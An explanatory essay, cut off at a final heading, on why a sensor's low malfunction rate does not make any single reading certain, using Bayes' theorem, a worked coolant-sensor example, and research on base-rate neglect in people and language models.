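# Sensor reliability and certainty: why "rarely malfunctions" does not make a reading certain

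## What a malfunction rate says, and what it leaves open

A sensor's reliability is how long it runs before it fails, or how rarely it gives a wrong output. Makers and operators often express it as a rate, such as one malfunction in 1,000 readings. Certainty means that the person or program relying on the sensor allows no possibility that it is wrong this time. People treat reliability as certainty when they say "that gauge never fails, so the tank must be empty," and programmers do the same when they store a sensor's output as a plain fact.

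The problem extends beyond physical sensors. An automated reasoner, a program that draws conclusions from its inputs and chooses actions, may depend on components such as a thermometer, a database query, a search tool or another model. A component here is any part whose output the reasoner takes in. Components can fail, though they usually do so rarely.

### Readings and facts

A reading is a component's output, and the fact is the state of the world that the reading is supposed to report. Measurement standards distinguish the two. JCGM's *indication*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, defines an indication as the value that an instrument provides, and notes that this value and the quantity being measured need not be of the same kind. For example, a thermocouple measures temperature but outputs a voltage. Electropedia's *indication* (2001), from the International Electrotechnical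 Commission's online dictionary, adds that the indicated value "is not necessarily the value of the measurand", where the measurand is the quantity that someone wants to know.

A misleading valve signal contributed to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's primary system and then stuck open, but according to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, control room instruments indicated that it was closed. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, lists the lack of a valve position indicator among the root causes and comments that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate substitute. The signal could be accurate about the command and still mislead anyone who took it as a report on the valve, so a failure rate for the signal circuit alone would not have included this event as a malfunction.

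A sensor's reading can differ from the fact without any malfunction. In *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors in the Situation Calculus*, Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque describe a sonar that measures a robot's distance from a wall. They expect its readings to vary with the true distance without matching it exactly, and in their simplest case small errors are more probable than large ones. These noisy readings still carry information about the distance. A sensor malfunctions when its output no longer depends on the fact in the normal way. A sonar that returns three metres wherever the wall stands has malfunctioned, but some of its readings will be right by luck, so a malfunction rate is not quite an error rate.

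Some malfunctions are obvious because the screen goes blank or an error message appears. In a silent failure, the sensor gives a plausible reading and no error signal. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, make the same distinction between "signaled" and "unsignaled" failures. (They use "silent failure" differently, for a system that delivers no output at all, which a user will often notice.) They also point out that the mechanism that detects failures can itself fail, by raising a false alarm or missing a real fault. So the absence of an error message does not guarantee that the sensor is working.

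### Three senses of "reliable"

Engineers, statisticians and philosophers all use the word "reliable", and they measure different things with it.

In engineering, Electropedia's *reliability* (2015) defines the measure as the probability of performing as required for a given time interval, under given conditions, which include stress levels, environment and maintenance. Electropedia's separate entry on *reliability* as an ability (2015) allows intervals in calendar time, operating cycles or distance run, and calls for the unit to be clearly stated. The unit matters because a component that malfunctions on one reading in 5,000 will do so about every three and a half days if a program reads it once a minute, but about once in fourteen years if somebody reads it once a day. The definition also usually assumes that the item is working when the interval begins. A reliability figure for one year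 is therefore the chance that a working sensor will last the year, and an operator can't learn from it whether a sensor that has run unattended since last winter is working now.

Statisticians describe a detector's errors with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02 misses 5 of every 100 real cases and flags 2 of every 100 harmless ones. Either number can change without the other, and a single "accuracy" figure that combines them doesn't show which kind of mistake the detector makes.

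Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, apply the word "reliable" to ways of forming beliefs. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process with a high truth-ratio, meaning that most of the beliefs it produces are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar definition. Goldman left the required ratio vague, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that it need not reach 1.0, though it should be well above one half. Believing what an instrument shows is one such way of forming beliefs, and in 1973 David Armstrong used an instrument as a model for the whole idea, comparing a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature.

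The three senses can lead to very different ratings of the same device. Suppose a smoke alarm has no battery, the house has one fire in ten years, and the owner concludes every day from the silence that nothing is burning. An engineer would give the alarm a reliability of zero, since it cannot do its job. A statistician would report a sensitivity of zero, because the alarm misses every fire, but also a perfect false-alarm rate of zero. An epistemologist who simply tallies the owner's beliefs would rate them as highly reliable, since they are true on all but one of roughly 3,650 days. Many epistemologists would resist that last rating. The Stanford entry notes that the truth-ratio can be read as a propensity, which covers other possible circumstances as well as what actually happened. That reading counts against the owner's beliefs, because the owner would have formed the same belief if the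 kitchen had been on fire.

A malfunction rate is one of the engineer's measures of reliability. It does not determine the statistician's two numbers, which also depend on what the component outputs while it is malfunctioning. The epistemologist's truth-ratio depends on that output too, and on how common the reported condition is.

### Credence and certainty

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The textbook chapter *Probability* makes the general point that this number reflects the believer's ignorance of the outcome. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow doesn't know whether it will rain, but does not think that rain is 70 per cent true. Two people with different information can reasonably have different credences. Certainty is a credence of exactly 1, so a credence of 0.999 is not certainty, because it leaves one chance in a thousand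 of being wrong.

The same chapter illustrates the remaining terms with an example. Ten shapes lie on a table. Five are circles, four of the ten are unfilled, and exactly one is an unfilled circle. Someone picks a shape at random. Before learning anything about it, an onlooker should have a credence of 0.5 that it is a circle, which is the prior. The onlooker then learns that the shape is unfilled. Only one of the four unfilled shapes is a circle, so the credence should drop to 0.25, which is the posterior. Conditionalization is the rule that the new credence equals the old credence conditional on what was learned. Here, that is the old credence in "unfilled circle" divided by the old credence in "unfilled", or 0.1 divided by 0.4.

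The phrase "what was learned" is harmless in the shapes example, because the onlooker really does learn that the shape is unfilled, but it can cause errors with a sensor. The chapter describes a delivery robot with noisy sensors and argues that the robot's evidence is the particular pattern its sensor received, not the presence of a person in front of it. The robot could be mistaken about the person, but it is much less likely to be mistaken about the pattern. An automated reasoner that conditionalizes on "there is a person ahead" is therefore treating as evidence something its sensor did not establish.

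### The coolant sensor

The arguments below use the same invented example so that their numbers can be compared. A sensor sits in the cooling circuit of a machine, and an automated reasoner reads it at regular intervals. Each reading is either "overheating" or "normal". The sensor malfunctions on 1 reading in 1,000. When it malfunctions, it outputs "overheating" or "normal" with equal probability, whatever the true state of the coolant, and gives no error signal. All other readings are correct. The coolant is actually overheating at 1 reading in 10,000.

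The set-up is simpler than real life in several ways. The sensor has no noise, so every wrong reading comes from a malfunction. Malfunctions are equally likely whether or not the coolant is hot, which would be optimistic for many real sensors, since heat can damage them. The figures are also given, whereas a real operator would have to estimate them. These simplifications mostly favour the sensor, so any remaining doubt doesn't come from shoddy equipment or poor data.

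### From "it rarely malfunctions" to "act on it"

Suppose the coolant sensor outputs "overheating", and an engineer reasons that the sensor rarely malfunctions, so the reading is certain, so the machine should be shut down. This reasoning contains three inferences, and each needs its own support.

The engineer has moved from a rate over all readings to the probability that this reading is right. A rate is an average over a class, and individual members can differ from it. Idaho National Laboratory, for example, compiles industry-average figures for components in US commercial nuclear plants, and its update with data through 2020 typically draws on the years 2006 to 2020. Such figures describe how often pumps of some type fail to start across the industry, but a particular pump may be much better or worse. Even if the rate fits the coolant sensor exactly, the engineer also knows that this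 reading was "overheating" and not "normal", and one kind of reading may deserve much more trust than the other. Doctors face the same difficulty when they know the probability of the symptoms given the disease but need the probability of the disease given the symptoms. Getting from the first to the second takes Bayes' theorem and a prior. In the coolant example, the prior should make the engineer hesitate to trust the reading, because real overheating is rarer than malfunction.

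The engineer has also moved from high probability to certainty, which reliability does not supply in any of its three senses. Goldman's threshold allows a process that sometimes errs to produce justified beliefs. In an early account of knowledge published in 1931, Frank Ramsey required that a belief be true, certain and obtained by a reliable process. There would have been little point in listing certainty separately if a reliable process already guaranteed it. In engineering, Avižienis and colleagues hold that because faults are unavoidable, systems are "never totally available, reliable, safe, or secure", and that these attributes should be understood in a probabilistic sense. The difference between 0.9999 and 1 matters because, under conditionalization, contrary evidence can lower a credence of 0.9999 but not a credence of 1.

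The last step is to act on a reading without a check, meaning without any further test by another component or a person. Whether that is wise depends on how much harm a mistake would do as well as how probable it is. The textbook chapter uses the example of a driver to argue against acting on assumptions. A driver who assumes that there will be no accident doesn't bother with a seat belt, and one who assumes that there will be an accident stays at home. Wearing a belt is sensible for most people, but only a driver who considers both possibilities will see why. Avižienis and colleagues include severity when they define a dependable system as one that avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". One malfunction in 1,000 readings might be fine for a lawn sprinkler but intolerable for a reactor. It can also make sense to act on a reading that is probably wrong, such as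 by leaving a building when the fire alarm sounds even if most alarms there are false.

Someone with a credence of 1 in a reading has nothing to gain from checking it, because no result could change that credence. Mistakenly treating a reading as certain therefore removes the reason to run a check that might expose the mistake.

There is still a strong case for the shortcut, because nobody can check everything. A check relies on another component, whose reading may also be wrong, so checking has to stop at a reading that someone accepts. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence" and remark that the acceptance may be unthinking, or even unwilling, where there is no alternative. Most of this trust turns out well. People rely on clocks, kitchen scales and fuel gauges for years, and anyone who verified each reading would get far less done and be right only slightly more often.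 For a program that takes in thousands of readings an hour, checking them all could easily be a greater burden than the occasional error.

When a sensor rarely malfunctions, the effort of checking is a good reason to let most readings pass unchecked. That reason applies equally whether the reasoner's credence in a reading is 0.999 or 1. The machine's control program can accept "normal" from the coolant sensor all day without checking and still keep a small credence that the latest reading is wrong, so that it can reconsider if a pressure gauge or a smell of burning gives it reason to.

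## The probability that a particular reading is right

When the coolant sensor outputs "overheating", Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the coolant is overheating. It combines the malfunction rate (1 reading in 1,000), the frequency of overheating (1 in 10,000) and what the sensor outputs when it malfunctions.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Write H for "the coolant is overheating" and E for the reading. The credence in H given E is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of E. The probability that both are true is the prior for H times the probability that the sensor outputs E when H is true. This gives the theorem in its usual form:

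P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The same steps work for the possibility that H is false:

P(not H | E) = P(not H) × P(E | not H) / P(E)

Dividing one line by the other removes P(E), which is often awkward to work out:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so odds of 4 mean a probability of 4/5. The last line therefore means that the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reading is if H is true than if H is false.

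In this form, the likelihood ratio depends on how the sensor behaves, and the prior odds depend on how often the machine's coolant overheats. If the operator moves the sensor to another machine and it behaves the same way there, its likelihood ratio stays the same, but its alarms may be much more or much less likely to be right.

### An alarm and a "normal" reading

When the coolant is overheating, the sensor outputs "overheating" on every reading where it works and on half of those where it malfunctions, so the probability of an alarm is 0.999 + 0.0005 = 0.9995. When the coolant is fine, only a malfunction can produce an alarm, so the probability of one is 0.0005. The likelihood ratio is 0.9995/0.0005 = 1,999. The prior odds of overheating are 1 to 9,999, so the posterior odds after an alarm are 1,999 to 9,999. The probability that the coolant is overheating is therefore about 0.17, which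 means it is probably fine.

Suppose the sensor takes 20 million readings. The coolant is overheating at 2,000 of them, and the sensor gives an alarm at 1,999 of those. The coolant is fine at the other 19,998,000, but the sensor gives a false alarm at 9,999 of them. About one in six of the 11,998 alarms is therefore genuine. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies, and *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* describes them as helping people both picture the problem and compute the answer.

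The alarm is still strong evidence, because it raises the credence in overheating more than 1,600-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.17. The credence remains low after the alarm because the prior was very low.

A "normal" reading is far more trustworthy than an alarm. In the same 20 million readings, the sensor outputs "normal" nearly 19,990,000 times, and the coolant is overheating at only one of them, so the probability of overheating given a "normal" reading is about 5 in 100 million. The sensor is right on 99.95% of its readings overall, but that figure describes neither kind of reading well, because five out of six alarms are false and "normal" readings are almost never wrong.

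An operator with a log of past alarms can sometimes calculate the probability that an alarm is right without knowing the sensor's false-alarm rate. *Data Reliability*, a set of lecture slides on interpreting sensor data, describes a warehouse motion alarm with a 99% chance of going off if a burglar enters. It goes off about three days a year, and burglaries happen about once a year. The alarm count gives P(E) directly, so the usual form of Bayes' theorem is enough. The probability that an alarm means a burglary is 0.99 × 1/3, or about one in three, which is much lower than the 99% figure alone might suggest.

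### The alarm as evidence of malfunction

The engineer can also calculate the probability that the sensor has malfunctioned, given that it reads "overheating". Before the reading, the odds of a malfunction are 1 to 999. A malfunctioning sensor outputs "overheating" half the time. A working sensor does so only when the coolant is overheating, which is 1 reading in 10,000. This reading is therefore 5,000 times as likely from a malfunctioning sensor as from a working one. Multiplying the initial odds by 5,000 gives odds of 5,000 to 999, so the probability of a malfunction rises from 0.001 to about 0.83.

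The quoted malfunction rate is a prior, the right credence that a reading is wrong before seeing it. The reading itself can change that probability greatly. A malfunction rate of one in a thousand readings is a poor reason to trust an alarm, because malfunctions are more common among alarms than among readings overall. People readily reason this way in daily life. Someone whose bathroom scale shows 20 kilograms less than yesterday suspects the scale, even if it has worked well for years.

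A reading raises the probability of malfunction whenever a broken sensor would produce it more often than a working one. A "normal" reading lowers that probability here, from 0.001 to about 0.0005, because a working sensor outputs "normal" nearly always and a broken one only half the time.

One alarm can be evidence both for overheating and for a broken sensor. Before the alarm, nearly all of the engineer's credence was on a working sensor and cool coolant. The alarm rules that combination out, so its credence moves to the two remaining explanations in proportion to how probable each was to begin with. A malfunction that happened to output "overheating" had a probability of 1 in 2,000, five times the probability of a genuine overheat reported by a working sensor, which was about 1 in 10,000.

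### Bovens and Hartmann's unreliable instrument

The coolant sensor is a special case of a model in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002), which explains how instruments that may be unreliable can support a hypothesis. The model uses four true-or-false variables. HYP is the hypothesis, CON is a testable consequence of it, REL is whether the instrument is reliable, and REP is whether the instrument reports that the consequence holds. In a cooling system, HYP might be "the pump has failed" and CON "the coolant is overheating".

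They connect these variables in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to those it directly influences. Arrows run from HYP to CON, and from both CON and REL to REP. No arrow connects HYP and REL, so learning whether the instrument is reliable would not, by itself, change anyone's credence in the hypothesis.

Five numbers complete the model:

- h is the prior for the hypothesis.
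- r is the prior that the instrument is reliable.
- p is the probability of the consequence if the hypothesis is true.
- q is the probability of the consequence if the hypothesis is false, which must be lower than p.
- a is the probability that an unreliable instrument gives a positive report.

The simplification is in how the instrument works. If it is reliable, its report is always correct. If it is unreliable, it gives a positive report with probability a whether or not the consequence holds, so it is no better than a randomizer. Bovens and Hartmann call a the randomization parameter. After one positive report, the credence in the hypothesis is:

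P(HYP | REP) = h(pr + a(1 − r)) / (hr(p − q) + qr + a(1 − r))

In their numerical example, h, r and a are all 1/2, p is 3/4 and q is 1/4, and a positive report raises the credence from 1/2 to 5/8. If the instrument tested the hypothesis directly (p = 1 and q = 0), the same report would raise it to 3/4. The coolant sensor does test its hypothesis directly, so p = 1 and q = 0, and with h = 0.0001, r = 0.999 and a = 0.5 the formula again gives 0.17.

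The randomization parameter limits how much one report can prove. The likelihood ratio of a positive report is greatest when p = 1 and q = 0, and then it equals:

1 + r / (a(1 − r))

A single positive report from this instrument cannot multiply the odds of a hypothesis by more than that, however closely the hypothesis is tied to what the instrument measures. For the coolant sensor, the limit is 1,999. If the sensor reported "overheating" every time it malfunctioned, the limit would be 1,000. If it did so in only 1 malfunction in 100, the limit would be about 100,000, and the credence in overheating after an alarm would be about 0.91 instead of 0.17.

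For a sensor that rarely fails, the sensor's effect on the probability that an alarm is right depends almost entirely on the product of a and (1 − r), the rate at which malfunctions generate false alarms. Halving a therefore raises that probability almost exactly as much as halving the malfunction rate. If a stayed at 0.5, the coolant sensor could malfunction only about once in 495,000 readings for a single alarm to justify a credence of 0.99.

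If heat can damage a sensor, leaving out an arrow between HYP and REL would be a mistake. Suppose the coolant sensor malfunctions on 1 reading in 10 while the coolant is overheating and on 1 in 1,000 otherwise. The credence in overheating after an alarm falls only from 0.17 to 0.16. But the sensor now misses 1 overheat in 20, so the probability of overheating after a "normal" reading rises a hundredfold, to about 5 in a million. That probability is still tiny, but an average malfunction rate would hardly reflect this increase, because the coolant so rarely overheats.

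Real instruments also fail partially. A thermometer that has drifted by three degrees is not fully reliable, but its readings still carry more information than random ones would. The all-or-nothing model suits components that either work or produce useless readings. For components that drift, it overstates both the accuracy of the good readings and the inaccuracy of the bad ones.

### Other priors and other ways of failing

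The table varies how common overheating is and what the sensor does when it malfunctions. The malfunction rate stays at 1 in 1,000. Each entry is the credence in overheating after one reading.

| Output during a malfunction | Alarm, prior 1 in 10,000 | Alarm, prior 1 in 1,000 | Alarm, prior 1 in 100 | "Normal", prior 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either reading, equally often (a = 0.5) | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 5 in 100 million |
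| Stuck on "overheating" (a = 1) | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Stuck on "normal" (a = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 10 million |

The sensor is the same across the top row, but its alarm goes from probably false on the left to probably true on the right. An alarm is about equally likely to be true or false when overheating is as common as false alarms, at about 1 reading in 2,000. An engineer can therefore roughly judge an alarm by comparing how often the reported event happens with how often the sensor falsely reports it.

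A prior can also change from hour to hour on the same machine. If a technician has just found a leak in the cooling circuit, a prior of 1 in 10,000 is now too low, and an alarm that would have been doubtful before the leak was found may be quite credible.

The sensor that sticks on "normal" gives a wrong reading only when it malfunctions while the coolant is overheating, which happens on 1 reading in 10 million. It is correct more often than the other two sensors, but it still misses 1 overheat in every 1,000, with no sign that anything is wrong.

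The entries of exactly 0 and 1 come from assuming that the sensor has no other way to fail. Bovens and Hartmann exclude these cases by requiring a to lie strictly between 0 and 1. If the sensor that normally sticks on "normal" also gave a false alarm on just one reading in a million, the credence after an alarm would drop from 1 to about 0.99. A reasoner should be wary of any certainty that depends on a complete list of failures, as few people can vouch for such a list. (A stuck sensor usually stays stuck, too, which affects what a second reading is worth.)

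### Base-rate neglect in people

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give the prior too little weight when combining it with evidence. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, traces the classic demonstrations to Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 prediction studies and Bar-Hillel's 1980 work on the cab problem. *Why Does Rubin's Vase Differ Radically From Optical Illusions?* presents a version of the problem in which 15% of a city's taxis are blue and the rest are green. A witness to a hit-and-run identifies the taxi as blue, and tests show that the witness is right 80% of the time. Most people put the probability that the taxi was blue at 80%, but Bayes' theorem gives 41%. The same mistake with the coolant sensor would put the probability of overheating after an alarm at 99.95%.

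A closely related mistake is the inverse fallacy, which confuses the probability of the reading given the fact with the probability of the fact given the reading. It often leads to the same wrong answer, so a single word problem can't always show which mistake someone made.

Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, separated the possible causes by varying the numbers. They told 28 practising radiologists about a hypothetical computer system that detects breast cancer in mammograms. On each of 20 trials, a radiologist saw the base rate of cancer (0.5% or 5%), the system's hit rate (95% or 100%), its false-alarm rate (from 5% to 95%) and its verdict, but not the mammogram. The radiologist then estimated the probability of cancer on a slider.

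The estimates were too high by 30 percentage points on average, and they varied widely. The base rate had no statistically significant effect on them, although it should have had a large one. With a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probability of cancer after a positive verdict is 9% at the lower base rate and 51% at the higher.

But neglect of the base rate can't be the whole explanation. When a system with a hit rate of 100% gives a negative verdict, the probability of cancer is zero whatever the base rate, yet the radiologists still gave estimates above zero. Branch and colleagues also concluded from their statistical models that neither base-rate neglect nor the inverse fallacy fully accounted for the answers. Branch and Hegdé (2023) followed up in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of probability estimation biases* by testing 23 people with no special training on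 scenarios that included breathalyzer tests and drones searching for snipers. Together, the measured factors explained only 30 to 45% of the total variation, and no single factor accounted for more than 53% of that explained portion.

Researchers also dispute how much such tasks reveal about ordinary judgment. *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses* points out that most of the experiments resemble algebra word problems, in which people must come up with Bayes' rule and apply it to supplied statistics. Radiologists at work instead look at the image and decide whether to recall the patient. The experiments are closer to the engineer's situation, with only a sensor's reading and a few published rates to go on.

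Someone can also use the theorem correctly with a bad prior. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* surveyed 414 family physicians, whose median estimate for the probability of breast cancer before any test was 10%, fifty times the 0.2% that the evidence supported. An engineer who overestimated the frequency of overheating by the same factor would have a credence of 0.91 in overheating after the alarm.

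### Base rates and language models

Language models can make the textbook error of ignoring base rates. *DIAG* (2026), a work on training models in mathematics, includes a problem in which machine A makes 60% of a factory's items with a 5% defect rate, and machine B makes the other 40% with a 3% defect rate. Asked for the probability that a defective item came from A, the model in training compared only the defect rates and answered 5/8, but the correct answer is 5/7. The model checked its answer by confirming that 5/8 and 3/8 add up to 1, which would be true however many items each machine made. The error is small here, but if A made only 1% of the items, the same shortcut would still give 62.5%, while the correct answer would be 1.66%.

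One example doesn't show how common the error is, and current frontier models seem to avoid it when a problem states every number. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of these models on problems that included reports from sources with known track records. The model had to infer whether a source was careful or careless, which is much like inferring REL in Bovens and Hartmann's network. In separate calls, each model gave the overall probability of a claim, the probability that the source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careful and if it was careless. The overall probability should equal the average of the last two, weighted by how likely the source was to be careful or careless.

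The models solved synthetic problems almost exactly when every number was stated, with an average mismatch of at most about 1.4 percentage points near a probability of one half. However, most models answered only five items of each such type. The mismatches grew when words such as "usually" replaced the numbers in problems with several linked claims, reaching the equivalent of roughly 16 points near one half for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 20 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Potash tested whether the models' answers were consistent, not whether they gave the base rate its proper weight. The problems also kept the probabilities that the models had to infer between 0.1 and 0.9, so none was as lopsided as the coolant sensor's case.

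*Represented but misread* (2026) directly measured how small open models use base rates. The models were told what share of a set of texts was AI-written, then judged whether texts from the set were. Models that had received only their initial training adjusted their judgments less than a Bayesian benchmark required. With one wording, the stated share multiplied the odds by only about 1.2 in Gemma 3 4B. After further training, that model and OLMo 2 overused the base rate, adjusting more than the benchmark required by an amount that depended on the wording.

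A model that responds strongly to a prior also needs a good one. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) kept a patient's clinical evidence fixed while telling models that the prior risk of needing ventilation was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%. The models' own risk estimates rose strongly with the number supplied. Bayes' theorem requires some rise if the supplied figure reflects information beyond the evidence the model already has. But misleading figures also shifted the estimates, and the errors were substantial when the supplied risk pointed away from the patient's actual outcome. An automated reasoner that takes its overheating rate from a different machine's manual would have the same problem, even if it did every later step correctly.

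## What happens when a reading is recorded as certain

An alarm from the coolant sensor justifies a credence of about 0.17 in overheating. A control program that stores "the coolant is overheating" as a fact assigns it a credence of 1 instead. Later evidence can usually correct an overestimate, but conditionalization can't lower a credence of 1.

### Why a probability of 1 never comes down

Write H for "the coolant is overheating" and E for anything the program learns later. If H has probability 1, then "not H" has probability 0, and so does "not H and E", because a combination can't be more probable than either of its parts. All of E's probability therefore lies in cases where H is true:

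P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(E) / P(E) = 1

This holds for every E with a probability above 0, however strongly it seems to count against H.

Suppose a technician now measures the coolant with ten hand thermometers, each of which independently gives the wrong answer 1 time in 100, and all ten read "normal". The first reading alone would lower a credence of 0.17 that the alarm is correct to about 0.002. A program that stored the alarm as a fact would still assign it a probability of 1 after all ten readings, and would therefore also assign a probability of 1 to every thermometer being wrong.

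The program also fails to update its credence that the sensor has malfunctioned. An alarm should raise that credence from 0.001 to 0.83, but the program conditionalizes on overheating instead of on the alarm. Because malfunctions in this example are equally common in hot and cool coolant, the credence stays at 0.001. If the program later checks the sensor's readings against the facts it stored from them, it will find a perfect record. This circular reasoning is known as bootstrapping.

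Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, describes irrational Ira, who is certain from the start that the moon is made of green cheese and that goblins control all puppies. Ira's credences obey the laws of probability, and conditionalization requires him to remain certain of these absurdities whatever he observes, as long as the observation is logically consistent with them. The control program started with a sensible prior, but a single alarm has left it equally unable to revise a certainty.

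The problem is worse if the sensor's next reading is "normal" and the program stores that as a fact too. To conditionalize on "not H", it must divide by the probability of "not H", which is 0. Delgrande notes in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Noisy Sensors* that the conditional probability is undefined in this case. The program has to stop or use a rule other than conditionalization. It could let the latest reading overwrite the earlier one, but then its credence in H would jump between 1 and 0, and the earlier alarm would have no effect on its current credence.

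A more careful rule would let the program withdraw a stored fact. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that certainties can be given up through a separate step of retraction. Dunn (2010), in *Bayesian Epistemology and Having Evidence*, gives evidence a probability of 1 and accepts that losing evidence therefore requires a modified form of conditionalization. One version he discusses is hypothetical prior conditionalization, in which a reasoner keeps its original prior and recalculates its credences from the evidence it still has. The control program could do this if it recorded the source of each fact, but only after somebody had found the error.

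### Jeffrey's rule

Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1965 that a reasoner could take in a claim without becoming certain of it. Suppose that an observation changes the credence in H to some number q between 0 and 1. For any other claim X, Jeffrey's rule gives the new credence as:

new P(X) = P(X | H) × q + P(X | not H) × (1 − q)

If there are more than two possibilities, the sum has one term for each. When q is 1, the second term disappears and the rule becomes ordinary conditionalization.

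Let X be "the pump has failed", and suppose that a failed pump causes 60% of overheats and always causes an overheat. A program that records the overheat as certain when the alarm sounds raises the probability of X to 0.6. With q at 0.17, Jeffrey's rule raises it to only 0.10, which might justify inspecting the pump but not ordering a new one.

Jeffrey's rule needs a value for q but doesn't supply one. Weisberg, in *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009), calls this the inputs problem and argues that the rule is empty without a solution, since a reasoner free to choose its inputs can get from any set of credences to any other. Jeffrey thought that the inputs came from unconscious or involuntary psychological processes, which are neither rational nor irrational. Weisberg disagrees, because someone who responds to the smell of strawberries by becoming more confident in Marxism has surely made a mistake.

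A programmer has to specify an explicit probability that an alarm is correct. The right value is 0.17, calculated using Bayes' theorem, a prior and a failure model. Using the sensor's overall accuracy, 0.9995, is tempting but would be base-rate neglect. Calculating the right value is the hard part, and Jeffrey's rule then only updates the program's other beliefs to match.

Because q is the credence the reasoner ends up with, evidence from repeated observations also can't accumulate. Delgrande points out that if a second observation gives the same claim the same q, the rule changes nothing. If it gives a different q, the later value replaces the earlier one, so the order matters. Weisberg accepts Marc Lange's defence of the rule on the question of order. Suppose someone glances twice at a jellybean in dim light, and the first glance raises their credence that it is red from 0.1 to 0.8, and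 the second raises it to 0.9. Reversing the two numbers doesn't describe the same glances in reverse order, because a glance that raised the credence from 0.1 to 0.9 must have been much clearer than one that raised it from 0.8 to 0.9. That defence is sound, but it means that q depends on what the reasoner believed before the glance as well as on what they saw.

### Finding out later that the sensor was broken

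Weisberg's main objection is that Jeffrey's rule can leave a credence unchanged after the reasoner discovers that the source of the evidence was bad. If the technician opens the coolant sensor after the alarm and finds that it had malfunctioned, the alarm is worthless as evidence, so the credence in overheating should go back to 0.0001. Under Jeffrey's rule, with the input applied to "overheating" and "not overheating", it stays at 0.17.

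Jeffrey's rule and ordinary conditionalization are both rigid, which means that they leave every probability conditional on the input claim unchanged. Here the input claim is that the coolant is overheating. Let M be the claim that the sensor malfunctioned. Before the alarm, M is independent of overheating, so its probability is 0.001 whether or not the coolant is overheating. Rigidity keeps both figures at 0.001 after the alarm. Because the update can't create a link between the two claims, learning M afterwards can't change the credence in overheating.

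Weisberg's example is a jellybean that looks red in a room where the lights later turn out to be red-tinted. Discovering the tint removes the reason for trusting the jellybean's appearance, but is not by itself evidence about the jellybean's colour. Epistemologists call such a discovery an undercutting defeater.

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied the rule to the wrong set of possibilities, one for which rigidity clearly fails, and that later defeaters work as they should on an appropriate set. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also denies that there is a problem. J. Dmitri Gallow, however, finds Weisberg's argument compelling. He thinks the problem arises because neither rule tells a reasoner how to respond to evidence whose meaning depends on the reasoner's theories, and he proposes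 a holistic updating rule that does. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, develops a less rigid rule by generalizing Jeffrey's approach to cases where learning that something is true also changes one's views about how it is true.

Wagner's reply works well for the coolant sensor. The program can divide the possibilities by the sensor's status as well as the coolant's temperature. After an alarm, it should have a credence of 0.1665 in "working and hot", 0.8334 in "malfunctioning and cool", about 0.0001 in "malfunctioning and hot", and 0 in "working and cool". If it then learns that the sensor malfunctioned, only the two malfunctioning cases remain, and the credence in overheating drops to the correct value, 0.0001. However, somebody had to calculate those four inputs from the prior and the failure model. Weisberg anticipates this kind of reply and objects that if the reasoner can pick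 whatever set of possibilities gives the right answer, the choice of inputs determines the answer. For someone building a reasoner, that is a good argument for putting the failure model inside the program, so that the program calculates the inputs explicitly.

### Virtual evidence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl described another way to enter uncertain evidence, called virtual evidence, in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. The program receives a likelihood ratio instead of an updated credence, and multiplies its current odds by that ratio. For an alarm from the coolant sensor, the ratio is 1,999.

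This solves part of the inputs problem, because the ratio, unlike q, doesn't depend on the prior. If a leak has made overheating more likely, the ratio is still 1,999, but a q of 0.17 is now too low. The order of the readings no longer matters either, since the ratios can be multiplied in any order. But the program should enter each reading only once. If it accidentally entered the same alarm twice, it would put the probability of overheating above 0.99.

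Hartry Field had suggested much the same input in 1978 as a repair to Jeffrey's rule. Weisberg objects that it lets only one background belief affect the result, the prior for the claim itself. In one version of the jellybean case, a glance raises the credence in red from 1/10 to 9/10, which multiplies the odds by 81. Weisberg uses a 2002 theorem of Wagner's to show that the glance must multiply the odds by 81 even when the observer has already noticed the red-tinted lights, if the order of the two experiences isn't to matter.

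The coolant program has the same weakness. Its ratio of 1,999 accounts for the malfunction rate, so it is right only for someone who doesn't know whether the sensor is working. If the technician has just reported that the sensor is broken, the ratio for its next alarm should be 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. A program that doesn't represent the sensor's status can't make that adjustment, or undo the original multiplication if the report comes after the alarm.

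Virtual evidence is still reasonable for a cheap component that nobody will inspect, since the program is unlikely to learn anything about the component's status.

### Recording the reading itself

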